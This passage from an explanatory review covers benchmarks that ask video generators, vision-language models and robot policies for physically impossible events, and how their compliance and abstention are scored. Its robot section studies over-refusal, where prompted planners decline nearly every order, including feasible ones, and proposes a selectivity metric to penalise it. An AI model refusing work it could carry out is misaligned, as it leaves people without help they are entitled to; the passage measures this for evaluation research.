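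A high *D* doesn't prove that a model relies on heuristics. Even an ideal generator would revert to normal physics more often when the prompt leaves out the outcome, because a clip of a falling apple then contradicts only one part of the prompt instead of two. Restating the altered law in different words in that version can make the two prompts provide about equally strong evidence against the prior.

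Cui and colleagues ran this comparison only for possible events. They removed the stated outcome from 195 prompts about such events, such as the ringing clock that grows quieter in a foam-lined box, and had Seedance 2.0 generate the clips again. The share that passed on physics was 62.6% with the outcome and 59.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49). So Seedance mostly doesn't need the prompt to state how an ordinary event will end. Both hypotheses predict this, since the model could either work out the ending or recall it. Distinguishing between them would require removing the outcome from impossible prompts as well.

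*PhyGround* (2026) adds an expected outcome to every prompt because many events have several physically acceptable endings. Without a stated outcome, raters can't tell whether a clip shows the expected ending, and the evaluation becomes hard to reproduce. Adding one makes scoring more reliable but turns part of the physics test into a test of instruction following. Where possible, it is better to choose events with only one ending. For example, the law in the prompt determines which way an apple moves when released in mid-air.

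### The consequence test

A consequence test checks whether everything else in the scene follows correctly from the one broken law. In a kitchen where gravity pulls up, the chairs, the fruit bowl and the water in the sink should rise along with the apple, and the apple should speed up as it rises. A generator that draws only what the prompt describes will show the apple rising but leave the chairs on the floor.

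This makes a success much more informative, because the prompt contains so little of the answer. Continuing the example, suppose a world model gets the unstated consequences right 80% of the time and heuristics only 10%. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 8, so a success raises the probability that the model used a world model from 50% to 89%.

Raters can check some consequences without knowing how strong the altered gravity is. An object released from rest under a steady pull *g* covers a distance *d* = ½*gt*², so for two objects in the same clip

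*t*₁ / *t*₂ = √(*d*₁ / *d*₂)

*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* uses this ratio for ordinary falls because the strength of gravity, the scale of the picture and the frame rate cancel out. It works equally well for objects that fall upwards. An apple released 2 metres below the ceiling should take twice as long to reach it as one released half a metre below. *Principia* (2026) also scores how consistent events are within each generated video, which requires no reference footage.

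A generator could still pass the timing check by flipping an ordinary clip of falling apples upside down. A prompt that reverses gravity for the apple but not for a pear beside it prevents this, because flipping the clip would make the pear rise too.

### Whether altered laws have correct consequences

Nobody can film the right answer to these requests because no real system follows altered laws, and some requests may not have a right answer. In the request for a balance whose empty pan sinks, the melon on the other pan should float off if its weight has reversed. If the beam instead responds the wrong way round to normal weights, the melon should stay on its pan and rise with it. The prompt doesn't specify which law has changed, so a rater who marks either clip wrong is relying on their own assumption about how the balance works.

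A simulator can compute the consequences of a physically impossible request once the tester specifies the law. Reversing gravity, for example, gives a definite path for every object in the scene, including those the prompt doesn't mention. *PhyCoVE* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, uses this approach on 110 simulated scenes. It changes one quantity, such as the scene's gravity or an object's stiffness, and simulates the rest of the video again with the same camera and lighting, so any difference between the two videos must come from the edit. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) does the same for 2,832 variations, some of which alter only an object's mass. In those cases, the first frame looks identical in both versions, so a model can't get the answer from its appearance.

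Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, also use the simulator to measure what a generator has done. They gave ten image-to-video generators a first frame and a prompt with stated physical values, including gravity from 1.62 m/s², as on the Moon, to 24 m/s². They simulated the same scene under many values of gravity and found the one that best matched the generated clip's movement. In one example, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, but the objects in MiniMax-H3's clip moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's. The correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 across the ten generators. The same method gave a correlation of +0.77 for simulated videos that had the requested gravity.

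A second measure used pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a slow-moving book leaves a can on the table, while a faster one tips it onto a shelf. Every generator got both outcomes right in fewer than half of the cases that could be judged, even though some prompts stated what should happen.

These results give little support for a world model in which gravity can vary, but they don't rule one out. The generators may represent gravity without connecting it to a number in a prompt. Li and colleagues found that further training on simulated videos with stated values reduced the errors, even for types of interaction left out of that training. Some of the failure may therefore come from how the generators connect words to motion. Most of the values are physically possible somewhere, so this is an easier test than reversed gravity.

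In *InfiniteWorld*, Zhang, Cheng and Peng (2026) test VLMs on simulated videos with physical laws that are further from experience. These include inverted gravity and "chiral deflection", a sideways acceleration that depends on an object's direction of motion. The simulator supplies the correct answer to each question about a video. The researchers also ask every question without the video to measure how often a model can answer from the wording and familiar physics alone. Models often gave the answer that would be right on Earth even after seeing the altered motion.

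A simulator can determine the correct outcome of a request only if the request corresponds to a change in its equations. Reversed gravity does, and so does a ball that bounces higher each time. Milk that pours into a glass without raising the level is harder, because the tester has to decide where the milk goes. A balance under the glass should show no added weight if the milk vanishes on contact, but a gain if it is squeezed into the same space. For such a request, raters can fairly check only the consequences that hold under every reasonable interpretation, such as the jug emptying and the glass staying upright.

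## Asking video generators for impossible events

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which produce a clip by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. To train one, developers compress real clips into grids of numbers and add noise to them. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the clip's caption. The finished model turns a prompt into a video in four steps:

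1. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, *c*.
2. A program called the sampler fills a grid with random noise, which depends on the seed. The grid represents the whole clip in compressed form, so it covers all the frames at once.
3. The network predicts which part of the grid is noise, and the sampler removes some of it. The model repeats this step, often dozens of times.
4. A decoder turns the clean grid into frames.

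The prompt influences the clip in step 3, and most systems strengthen this influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers leave out some of the captions, so the network also learns to predict noise without one. When generating a clip, the sampler runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(*z*ₜ, ∅) + *w* × (ε(*z*ₜ, *c*) − ε(*z*ₜ, ∅))

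- *z*ₜ is the noisy grid at step *t*.
- *c* is the encoded prompt, and ∅ is an empty prompt.
- ε(*z*ₜ, *c*) is the network's noise prediction with the prompt, and ε(*z*ₜ, ∅) is its prediction without one.
- *w* is the guidance scale. At 1, the sampler just uses the prediction with the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever the prompt changed.
- ε̃ is the noise estimate that the sampler uses.

Some newer models predict a direction of change instead of the noise, but the formula has the same form.

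### Where an impossible prompt meets the prior

The prediction without a prompt carries the prior. A sampler that used nothing else would produce footage like the training clips, in which wine stays in its glass. The difference between the two predictions carries what the words add, and *w* multiplies only that difference. In terms of probability, guidance roughly changes Bayes' rule to

*p*(clip | prompt) ∝ *p*(clip) × *p*(prompt | clip)ʷ

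Suppose again that a still glass of wine is a million times more likely than a rising column of wine, and that the words fit the rising wine 10,000 times better. With *w* = 1, the still glass is 100 times more likely overall. With *w* = 2, the factor of 10,000 is squared to 100 million, which makes the rising wine 100 times more likely.

This works only if the network has learned what the words look like on screen. Gu and colleagues note that the automatic captions in training data name the main objects and events but routinely leave out finer physical details. A network trained on them may link "wine" and "glass" to pictures, but not "reversed gravity". The still glass and the rising wine then fit the prompt equally well. Guidance raises the ratio of their fits to a power, and since that ratio is 1, no guidance scale can separate them.

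A still glass could therefore mean that the prior outweighed the prompt or that the prompt had no effect on the physics. Raising *w* would help tell these apart, since it should increase compliance only in the first case. But high values also distort colours and shapes, and commercial services seldom let users change the setting. Cui and colleagues, for example, kept the providers' default guidance.

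Developers can also use guidance to favour ordinary physics. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) uses a description of the correct events as the prompt and replaces the empty prompt with descriptions of events that break physical laws. Guidance steers the clip away from these violations. A tester with access to the model could swap the two descriptions to steer the clip towards the violations.

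### Prompts that change on the way

Some commercial services have a language model expand a prompt before it reaches the generator, often without showing the user the expanded version. Gu and colleagues could not verify whether the commercial generators they tested did this, so they compared different wordings only on open models.

Rewriting prompts with a language model could make a generator look worse, because the language model may turn an impossible event into a sensible one. The prompt template in *From Priors to Perception* tells the language model not to "correct" or rationalise the violation, presumably because the template's designers expected it to. Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the detailed versions of their prompts, and told it to produce "a fluent sentence, not nonsense". That instruction could have led GPT-4o to make the impossible events sensible, though human annotators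 checked the results.

Rewriting could also make a generator look better. If the language model predicts that the wine will hit the ceiling and adds this to the prompt, the generator only has to draw it. Gu and colleagues found that adding physical consequences to a prompt raised the success rates of all seven open generators they compared, from an average of 12.9% to 15.3%. That comparison covers all their prompts, most of which describe possible events.

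### How often generators comply

Four benchmarks have asked video generators for impossible events. Their headline scores range from 0 to 84%, largely because they count different things.

| Benchmark | Generators with reported scores | Prompts | What the score counts | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyWorldBench (Gu and colleagues) | 12, from 2024 and early 2025 | 105 | Clips with the right objects, event and physical effects | 0–4.2% |
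| IPV-Bench (Bai and colleagues) | 10, from 2024 and early 2025 | 260 | Clips that look good and show the event | 10.0–37.3% |
| AV-Phys Bench (Cui and colleagues) | 3 commercial, from 2025 and 2026 | 53 | Clips whose picture, sound and timing show the violation | 11.3–20.8% |
| BRITE (Tilak and colleagues) | 5 commercial, from 2025 and 2026 | 100 | Questions about the clips with the answer "yes" | 59–84% |

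PhyWorldBench has 1,050 prompts in ten categories. One category, Anti-Physics, covers defying gravity, perpetual motion, objects that pass through each other, altered time and endless duplication. Each of these five topics has seven scenarios, each worded three ways, which makes 105 prompts. Three raters judged every clip by majority vote.

A clip passes on semantic adherence if it contains the requested objects and event, and on physical commonsense if it shows every physical effect listed for that prompt. The joint score, which requires both, ranged from 0.080 for LTX-Video to 0.312 for Pika 2.0 on fundamental physics. On Anti-Physics, it ranged from 0 to 0.042, with Kling 1.6 scoring highest, and the twelve generators together succeeded about 20 times in some 1,260 attempts.

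Semantic adherence also fell, from an average of 38% on fundamental physics to 10% on Anti-Physics. Generators can fail on this measure even when they get the objects right. When a prompt asks for a glass cup that passes through a table, the requested event is itself the violation, so a clip of the cup resting on the table fails on both semantic adherence and physics. The two scores therefore overlap more for impossible prompts than for ordinary ones.

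Impossibility may not be the main reason for the low joint scores. PhyWorldBench's Scale and Proportions category tests how forces and materials behave at different sizes. Its prompts describe ordinary physics, yet joint scores ranged from 0 to 3.7% and averaged 1.3%, slightly below the Anti-Physics average of 1.7%. Generators of that period failed at almost anything physically demanding. The 14-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Cosmos also did no better at violations than the 7-billion-parameter version, as both scored 2.0% on Anti-Physics.

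IPV-Bench reports better results for the same generation of models. Its best performer, the open model Mochi 1, produced a clip that both looked good and showed the requested event for 37.3% of prompts, just ahead of the commercial generator Hailuo at 36.2%. But these prompts also cover social customs and other subjects outside physics. All ten generators followed prompts about physical laws less often than any other kind, with rates from 11.7% for Luma to 44.2% for Mochi 1.

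Even on physical prompts, the two benchmarks give different results. CogVideoX-1.5 followed 29.4% of them in IPV-Bench but had no joint successes on Anti-Physics in PhyWorldBench. The benchmarks use different events and score them differently. IPV-Bench annotators judged only whether the clip accurately showed the impossible event, while a PhyWorldBench clip could fail on any item in its list. The IPV-Bench prompts also describe the violation at length. One describes a glass in which the water level "remains unchanged despite continuous pouring", which leaves little for the model to infer.

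### What they show instead

Gu and colleagues report that failures on Anti-Physics prompts often came from a more "reasonable" reading of the prompt, not from a failed attempt at the violation. Besides the still glass of wine, which came from Kling 1.6, their examples include:

- rain that falls normally instead of returning to the clouds (CogVideoX-1.5)
- an upside-down train that appears the right way up (Open-Sora)
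- a bicycle that should pedal itself but has a rider (LTX-Video)
- a coin that should keep splitting in two but stays single (Step-Video-T2V).

They don't say how many of the Anti-Physics failures were of this kind. They did count one form of substitution, in which the generator replaces the requested motion with a still or nearly still scene. Among 50 failed clips from each of the twelve generators, the share of still scenes ranged from 4% for LTX-Video and Open-Sora to 34% for Pika. The share tended to be higher for the better generators, because the weaker ones usually failed in cruder ways, such as distorting the objects.

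These 600 failures came from the whole benchmark, though, so many of the still scenes replaced events that were possible. Generators also replaced abrupt events with gentler ones. In a separate test with 20 pairs of prompts, they showed the right visual change in 42.1% of clips when it was gradual but only 22.1% when it was sudden, as when a glass shatters. A glass that falls onto a hard floor is less likely to survive than to break, but footage of it surviving is smoother. Some of the substitutions on impossible prompts may therefore reflect a bias toward calm, continuous motion rather than physical correctness.

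Bai and colleagues describe two types of failure. In one, the generator attempts the impossible event but the picture breaks down, which they attribute to prompts that differ from the training data. In the other, the clip shows everything in the prompt except the impossible event. They suggest that an overemphasis on physical laws may be limiting these models.

Both types are what one would expect from the guidance formula. If the prompt pulls hard against the prior, the sampler can end up with a grid unlike anything the network has learned to clean, and the clip comes out smeared or flickering. If the prompt pulls weakly, the clip shows a normal scene. On IPV-Bench's physical prompts, Sora had good visual quality in 98.8% of clips but followed the prompt in only 15.3%. Mochi 1 had good quality in 68.7% and followed the prompt almost three times as often as Sora. The models and their training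 differ, so the contrast illustrates the trade-off but doesn't prove it.

### Recognising an impossible clip

IPV-Bench also tests whether VLMs can recognise impossible events in generated videos. In a multiple-choice task, the model picks the description of the impossible event from five options, so guessing would score 20%. In an open-ended task, it describes what is impossible or unusual about the video, and a language model rates the answer against a human explanation.

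The open-ended task was much harder than multiple choice. LLaVA-Next, an open model, had the best multiple-choice score at 86.4% but scored only 34.4 on open answers. GPT-4o had the best open-answer score of any model at 49.1, while people scored 82.7 on a sample of 100 questions. These models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Physical violations were the hardest for every model to explain. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because more of them require comparing frames over time.

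GPT-4o's overall open-answer score of 49.1 can't be an average of its scores in the four domains, which range from 58.2 for physical laws to 75.5 for biological ones. The overall and domain scores must therefore come from different calculations, so the size of the gap between GPT-4o and people is uncertain.

A third task is to identify whether the video is AI-generated. The results are weak evidence of physics knowledge, because a model can answer from visual artefacts or guess from the style.

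The generation and recognition tests used different models, so they can't show whether a single system recognises violations it can't produce. Researchers can test recognition in video generators, which don't answer questions, by comparing the likelihoods they assign to possible and impossible clips.

### Whether strong priors block compliance

AV-Phys Bench, published in May 2026, tests generators that produce sound as well as video. Of its 321 prompts, 53 ask for violations of physics. Some fit that description only loosely, since a cat that barks violates biology more than physics. The scores below cover only physical commonsense, which on these prompts means showing the requested violation.

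| Generator | Ordinary prompts | Impossible prompts | Clips with the violation | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.208 | 11 of 53 | 68.5% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.343 | 0.189 | 10 of 53 | 44.9% |
| Veo 3.1 (fast version) | 0.216 | 0.113 | 6 of 53 | 47.7% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that Seedance has relatively strong physical priors and follows instructions too weakly to override them. They attribute the failures of Kling and Veo to a mix of weaker priors and poor instruction following.

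The scores give this account little support. If strong priors were the main obstacle, the generator with the best ordinary physics should have complied least, but Seedance scored highest on both ordinary and impossible prompts. Its relative drop between the two was the largest mainly because its ordinary score was the highest. It would still have had the largest drop if all three generators had shown violations in 20% of clips.

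There are also too few impossible prompts to rank the generators. Seedance and Kling differ by only one clip. Seedance and Veo differ by more, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 12% to 33% for Seedance and about 5% to 23% for Veo), so that difference could also be due to chance. But on the 268 ordinary prompts, the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The account could still be true, because Seedance may be better than the others at rendering scenes and following prompts in general, which could hide the effect of a stronger prior. Its lead over Kling did shrink from 32 percentage points on ordinary prompts to 2 on impossible ones. But that would also happen if Seedance had learned from more or better examples of ordinary events, which wouldn't help it depict impossible ones.

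Individual clips are better evidence. One prompt asks for a voice that becomes clearer and brighter when the speaker closes a helmet visor. Seedance produced the helmet and the voice, but the voice became muffled, as it would in reality. Another prompt asks for a microphone that makes a voice quieter and more muffled when held close to the mouth. Seedance instead added the pops and bursts of breath that a real microphone picks up. In these clips, as in the one with the wet gym floor, most of the scene was right and the error matched normal physics. A generator that was just bad at following prompts would be less likely to make such specific errors. Still, these are only three of the 42 prompts Seedance failed, and Cui and colleagues selected them as illustrations.

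The prior may favour familiar footage rather than correct physics. *Principia* found that none of six leading generators scored above 0.45 on ordinary physics, although all scored around 0.8 on visual quality. Their failure to depict impossible events is therefore unlikely to come from knowledge of physics.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested the idea of a return to normal physics directly. If a generator falls back on a single default, such as the Earth's gravity *g*₀, the gravity in its clips should follow

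*ĝ* = α*g* + (1 − α)*g*₀

where *g* is the requested value and *ĝ* the measured one. An α of 1 means that the generator follows the request, and an α of 0 means that it always returns the default. They also considered a rival possibility, in which the generator sticks at the nearest value that is common in training footage.

Neither fitted the two generators whose results depended on the seed, because each seed had its own default. One of them, DynamiCrafter, made balls bounce back to nearly their full height, regardless of the bounciness requested in the prompt. Real balls don't do this, so the default wasn't normal physics. These are older models, the test scenes were simple drawings unlike most training footage, and only a quarter of DynamiCrafter's clips had motion clear enough to measure. Even so, generators that fail to show a requested violation don't always default to real physics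 instead.

### The right subject and the wrong action

BRITE helps to locate the failure within a clip. Tilak and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of five generators and had two annotators answer yes/no questions about the results. The questions cover the subject, the action, the environment, the sound and whether sound and picture are in time. The prompts fall equally into four categories:

| Generator | Physical | Biological | Social | Temporal | Overall |
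|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen4.5 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sora 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| PixVerse 5.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The scores are much higher than in the other benchmarks because each is the share of questions answered yes, not a share of clips. Suppose a prompt asks for a snail racing through a garden, and the clip shows it crawling at its usual pace. The answers to "Is it a snail?" and "Is it in a garden?" are yes, and only the answer about speed is no, so the clip scores 67% without showing anything impossible. Annotators also answered yes when they were unsure.

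Runway's lead is probably an artefact too. Gen4.5 produces no sound, so its score leaves out the questions about audio and timing, which were among the hardest for the other four. On the visual questions alone, a simple average of the subject, action and environment scores gives 0.85 for Sora 2, 0.83 for Runway and 0.82 for Veo.

The gap between subject and action is more informative than the totals. Every generator scored at least 0.82 on subjects but no more than 0.65 on actions:

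| Generator | Subject | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen4.5 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sora 2 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| PixVerse 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The gap varies with the kind of prompt. Across the five generators, the subject score was higher than the action score in 85% of clips for prompts that altered time, 77% for physical violations, 62% for biological ones and 34% for social ones. Tilak and colleagues conclude that the generators are closer to image compositors than to world simulators.

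BRITE has no ordinary prompts for comparison, but its social category is close to a control, which the other benchmarks lack. A toddler instructing a parent, or a wedding where everyone wears gym clothes, is unusual but possible. The generators handled these prompts fairly well, so unusualness alone doesn't explain why they had trouble with physical violations. The comparison is imperfect because physical violations can also require unusual movement, such as a person floating upwards after jumping off a cliff, which a wedding in gym clothes doesn't.

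The scores measure the services as much as the models, because Tilak and colleagues used the companies' chat interfaces, where a language model may have rewritten the requests. They generated one clip per prompt. Qwen3 Max is itself a language model and presumably passed the prompts to a separate video generator.

### Newer generators

Since these tests, OpenAI has shut down Sora as a commercial video generator, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*. The article covers WorldReasonBench, which gives a generator a starting scene and checks whether the continuation makes sense. Seedance 2.0 came first overall, but the fast version of Veo 3.1 led on world knowledge, which includes physics. In AV-Phys Bench, the same version of Veo was well behind Seedance on ordinary physics, so it is unclear which model has the stronger physical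 prior.

Two evaluations from the second half of 2026 cover MiniMax-H3, an open-weight generator that accepts text, images, video and sound. Both test possible events, so they are only indirect evidence about impossible ones. In *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left the key information out of the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the other inputs. In one task, the inputs show three cups of different materials, and the model must infer from a sound which of them fell off the table. MiniMax-H3 succeeded in 41.97% of 517 cases overall and in 27.40% of those that required using sound to interpret a picture.

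These cases correspond to a possible event with the outcome left out, and MiniMax-H3 fails more than half of them. Some of the failures may come from difficulty combining sound and pictures, though, rather than from the physics.

Li and colleagues found a different weakness. For conditions close to the point where the outcome changes, MiniMax-H3 showed the right outcome 67% to 70% of the time, depending on prompt wording. But in the pairs with opposite outcomes, such as the slow and the fast book, it got both right only 19% to 23% of the time. If success on one were independent of success on the other, it would get both right about 46% of the time. The two scores cover somewhat different cases, but the pattern suggests that the model often shows the same outcome whatever the stated condition. A generator that does this would also tend to fail impossible requests, even if its prior did not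 specifically favour correct physics.

MiniMax-H3 made objects start moving in the right order in 54% of cases, compared with 1% to 28% for the other nine generators and 99% for simulated videos. Some of its errors may come from failing to connect a stated condition to the motion, rather than from an inability to produce the motion.

*PhyWorldBench* and its successors cannot separate these possibilities well because they don't pair each impossible prompt with an ordinary one about the same scene. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) uses a more suitable design for image generators. In each of its 1,092 groups of three prompts, one follows the normal laws, another alters a law and states the visible result, and the third alters the law without stating the result. A video version could apply the same test to motion, which a still image can't show.

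## Giving robots and embodied agents impossible instructions

A video generator can follow a prompt to show wine rising out of its glass, but a robot arm has to obey physics, so it can only try, and may break the glass. When a model's output is an action, attempting an impossible request therefore counts as an error. The right response is to abstain, ideally with a reason or a feasible alternative ("I can put the keyboard next to the cup").

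Scoring is easier for robots than for video because nobody has to judge what a correct violation of physics would look like. But inaction is still ambiguous, since a robot that does nothing may just be stuck.

### Planners that accept almost every order

Yeke and colleagues sort the orders a robot should decline into eight categories. Five of them concern things the robot cannot do or need not do:

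- **Physical infeasibility:** the order breaks a physical or spatial constraint of the scene, as with the keyboard and the cup.
- **Missing capability:** the robot lacks the necessary sense or tool, such as a nose.
- **Contradictory instructions:** no action meets every requirement, as in "Give me the red wooden block without touching it".
- **Missing object:** someone asks for a rubber duck and there isn't one.
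- **False premise:** the order assumes something untrue about the scene, such as that a dark monitor is on.

The other three cover unclear orders, such as "Move that over there" or a request for the speaker's favourite drink. These orders call for a clarifying question and have little to do with physics.

To build the test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in 1,250 images from robotics datasets, with their sizes, states and locations. Fixed rules picked out combinations that should make a robot abstain, and templates turned them into 6,069 orders. Six VLMs acting as planners received each image with its order. Another model judged whether each reply was a plan or an abstention. The table gives abstention rates from May 2026.

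| Model | Physical infeasibility (50 orders) | Missing capability | Contradictory | Missing object | False premise | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.0% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 75.2% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% | 59.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 6.0% | 19.6% | 16.6% | 31.7% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
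| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 5.4% | 23.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

The six models abstained in 28 of 300 attempts at physically infeasible orders (9%), compared with 41% for missing objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 13 of the 28 abstentions. The other five models each abstained on one to five orders, which is too few to rank them.

The physical category is also narrow, because all 50 orders come from one rule that compares size classes and flags any object larger than its container. The orders test only judgements of size, not gravity or balance. The rule can also flag orders that are possible, since a wooden spoon may be bigger than the mug it stands in.

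Some replies that counted as failures look reasonable. When touching an object was banned, GPT-5.4 sometimes proposed pushing it with a cloth. The researchers class this as an unwarranted workaround, but a person might call it a feasible alternative.

More reasoning did not help overall. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.8% of orders at the low reasoning setting and 9.8% at the high setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may lead a model to construct workarounds. But GPT-5.4 Mini's abstentions on the physical orders rose from two to four out of 50, so the overall decline may not apply to those orders.

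Prompting made a much larger difference. The original prompt told each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task. The researchers added a statement that abstaining is valid, a list of situations that call for it, and an example from each category. On a subset of 1,000 orders, abstention rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

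With the new prompt, the Gemini model declined every physically infeasible order, though a proportional sample would contain only about eight of them. The new prompt also included a similar example, in which someone wants a chair inside a mug. Even so, a change in wording can't teach a model how big keyboards are. Either the model already had this knowledge and the first prompt discouraged it from objecting, or the new prompt made it object to nearly everything. The benchmark's scores can't show which explanation is right because it contains no feasible orders.

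### Scoring over-refusal

A test with only impossible orders rewards over-refusal, which means abstaining from orders that the robot could carry out. Suppose a test has 100 matched pairs, each with one feasible and one impossible order, and every policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) completes 90% of the feasible orders it attempts.

| Policy | Abstains on impossible orders | Abstains on feasible orders | Completes feasible orders | Selectivity *J* | Both halves right |
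|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 45% | 0 | about 22% |
| Refuses selectively | 80% | 10% | 81% | 70 points | about 65% |

On the impossible orders alone, the policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score and beats the selective one by 20 points. Selectivity corrects for this by subtracting one abstention rate from the other:

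*J* = *P*(abstain | impossible) − *P*(abstain | feasible)

This quantity is called Youden's *J* in statistics. It is zero for any policy that refuses without regard to feasibility. The last column is stricter, because a pair counts only if the policy completes the feasible order and abstains from the impossible one. The percentages assume that success on one half is independent of success on the other. Random refusal still scores above zero there, so it helps to report both numbers.

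The Gemini model's 93.6% would give a *J* of about 89 points if the model also refused 5% of feasible orders, but only about 4 points if it refused 90%. The existing pipeline could supply the missing feasible order in each pair. Its lists already record sizes and states, so the same rules could pick a container that is large enough or a monitor that is on.

### When a failure looks like a refusal

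Researchers have to infer whether a VLA has abstained from what the arm does. A failed task isn't enough evidence, because the policy may have reached for the original target and then fumbled the grasp. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) calls this "Failed Persistence".

The benchmark uses LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, and has 1,413 conflicting instructions of four kinds: contradictions, objects that aren't there, false spatial relations and physically infeasible actions. For each one, the same policy also runs the original, valid task from the same starting state. A failure on the conflicting task counts as a possible refusal only if the policy completed the valid one, because a policy that fails both may simply be bad at the task.

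The comparison then checks whether the policy gave up the original movements. One measure is how far the gripper approached the original target:

approach ratio = distance closed in the conflict run / distance closed in the valid run

If the gripper closes 38 cm in the valid run and 28 cm in the conflict run, the ratio is 0.74. A still arm scores 0. Another measure is how much the policy reduced its movements:

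action suppression = 1 − (movement intensity in the conflict run / movement intensity in the valid run)

A policy that holds still scores 1 on suppression. The physical-infeasibility results for eight policies are:

| Policy | Completes the valid task | Completes the original goal despite the conflict | Approach ratio | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.0% | 16.5% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
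| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.5% | 68.0% | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| π0 | 92.5% | 49.4% | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 20.8% | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| π0.5 | 96.2% | 59.0% | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| VLA-JEPA | 98.9% | 55.2% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| UniVLA | 87.0% | 54.0% | 0.82 | 0.08 |

On average, these policies completed the original task in 47% of runs with a physically infeasible instruction. This is the robot's version of substitution.

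OpenVLA's low completion rate overstates its caution. It reached the original goal in just 16.5% of conflict runs, the lowest rate of any policy, but its gripper still made 73% of its usual approach, and its movements were only 27% weaker. The pattern also holds across all four kinds of conflict when only failures with a successful valid run are counted. In those failures, the policies' average approach ratios ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 and their average suppression from 0.13 to 0.37.

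Hou and colleagues also report that the arm's path over the first 20 actions resembled its path in the valid run, with average similarities of at least 0.65 in these failures. This is weaker evidence than the approach and suppression measures, which rule out a motionless arm much better. The similarity formula gives 0.61 for an average gap of 5 cm between the two paths, so a motionless arm could score about 0.6 or more against one that moved steadily through 10 cm.

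A conflicting instruction is also an unfamiliar sentence, which alone could disrupt a policy, so the drop from 92% to 47% doesn't show that the policies detected the physical conflict either. A fairer control would be an equally unfamiliar instruction that the robot can carry out, like the trumpet on the balance.

Asking the policies to check the premises first did not reliably help, because it lowered success on valid tasks without making the policies more selective. For π0-FAST, completion of the original goal under conflict fell by 20.8 percentage points, but success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the falls were 5.4 and 20.2 points.

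### Searching before giving up

A robot that moves through a building can't tell from one view that an object is missing. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether navigation agents search properly before reporting that an object isn't there. They took instructions that send an agent to an object in a particular room and had a language model replace the object with a plausible one that isn't in the room. A vision model checked that the new object was absent. The original and altered instructions share a starting point and a target room, and the agent must end by declaring the target found or not found.

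An absent plate violates no law of physics, but the scoring deals with a problem that any test of abstention has. A correct "not found" is worth little if the agent never looked. For each run, the score is

*R* × *D* × *C* × ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ) × min(1, *p* / ℓ)

- *R* is 1 if the agent reaches the right room, and 0 otherwise.
- *D* is 1 if its final decision is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- *C* is the share of the room's objects that it has seen.
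- *p* is the distance it explores in the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search.

Suppose an agent gives up at the door after seeing 30% of the objects and covering a tenth of the reference distance. Even if it is right to give up, it scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. An agent that travels twice the reference distance while searching loses half its score.

ROAM, the researchers' own system, performed best in the study. It reached the right room and made the right decision in 37.6% of runs but scored only 6.1 out of 100. DUET, an existing navigation agent with a "not found" option added, did so in 33.8% of runs and scored 4.2. As written, the scoring metric even penalises an agent that immediately spots an object that is present and stops, so low scores don't always mean careless searches.

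Su and colleagues also examined cases where ROAM reported "not found" although the object was there. In 55.7% of them, the agent had failed to reach the right room, so its over-refusals came mostly from navigation errors rather than misjudgements about the object.

### Policies that barely need the instruction

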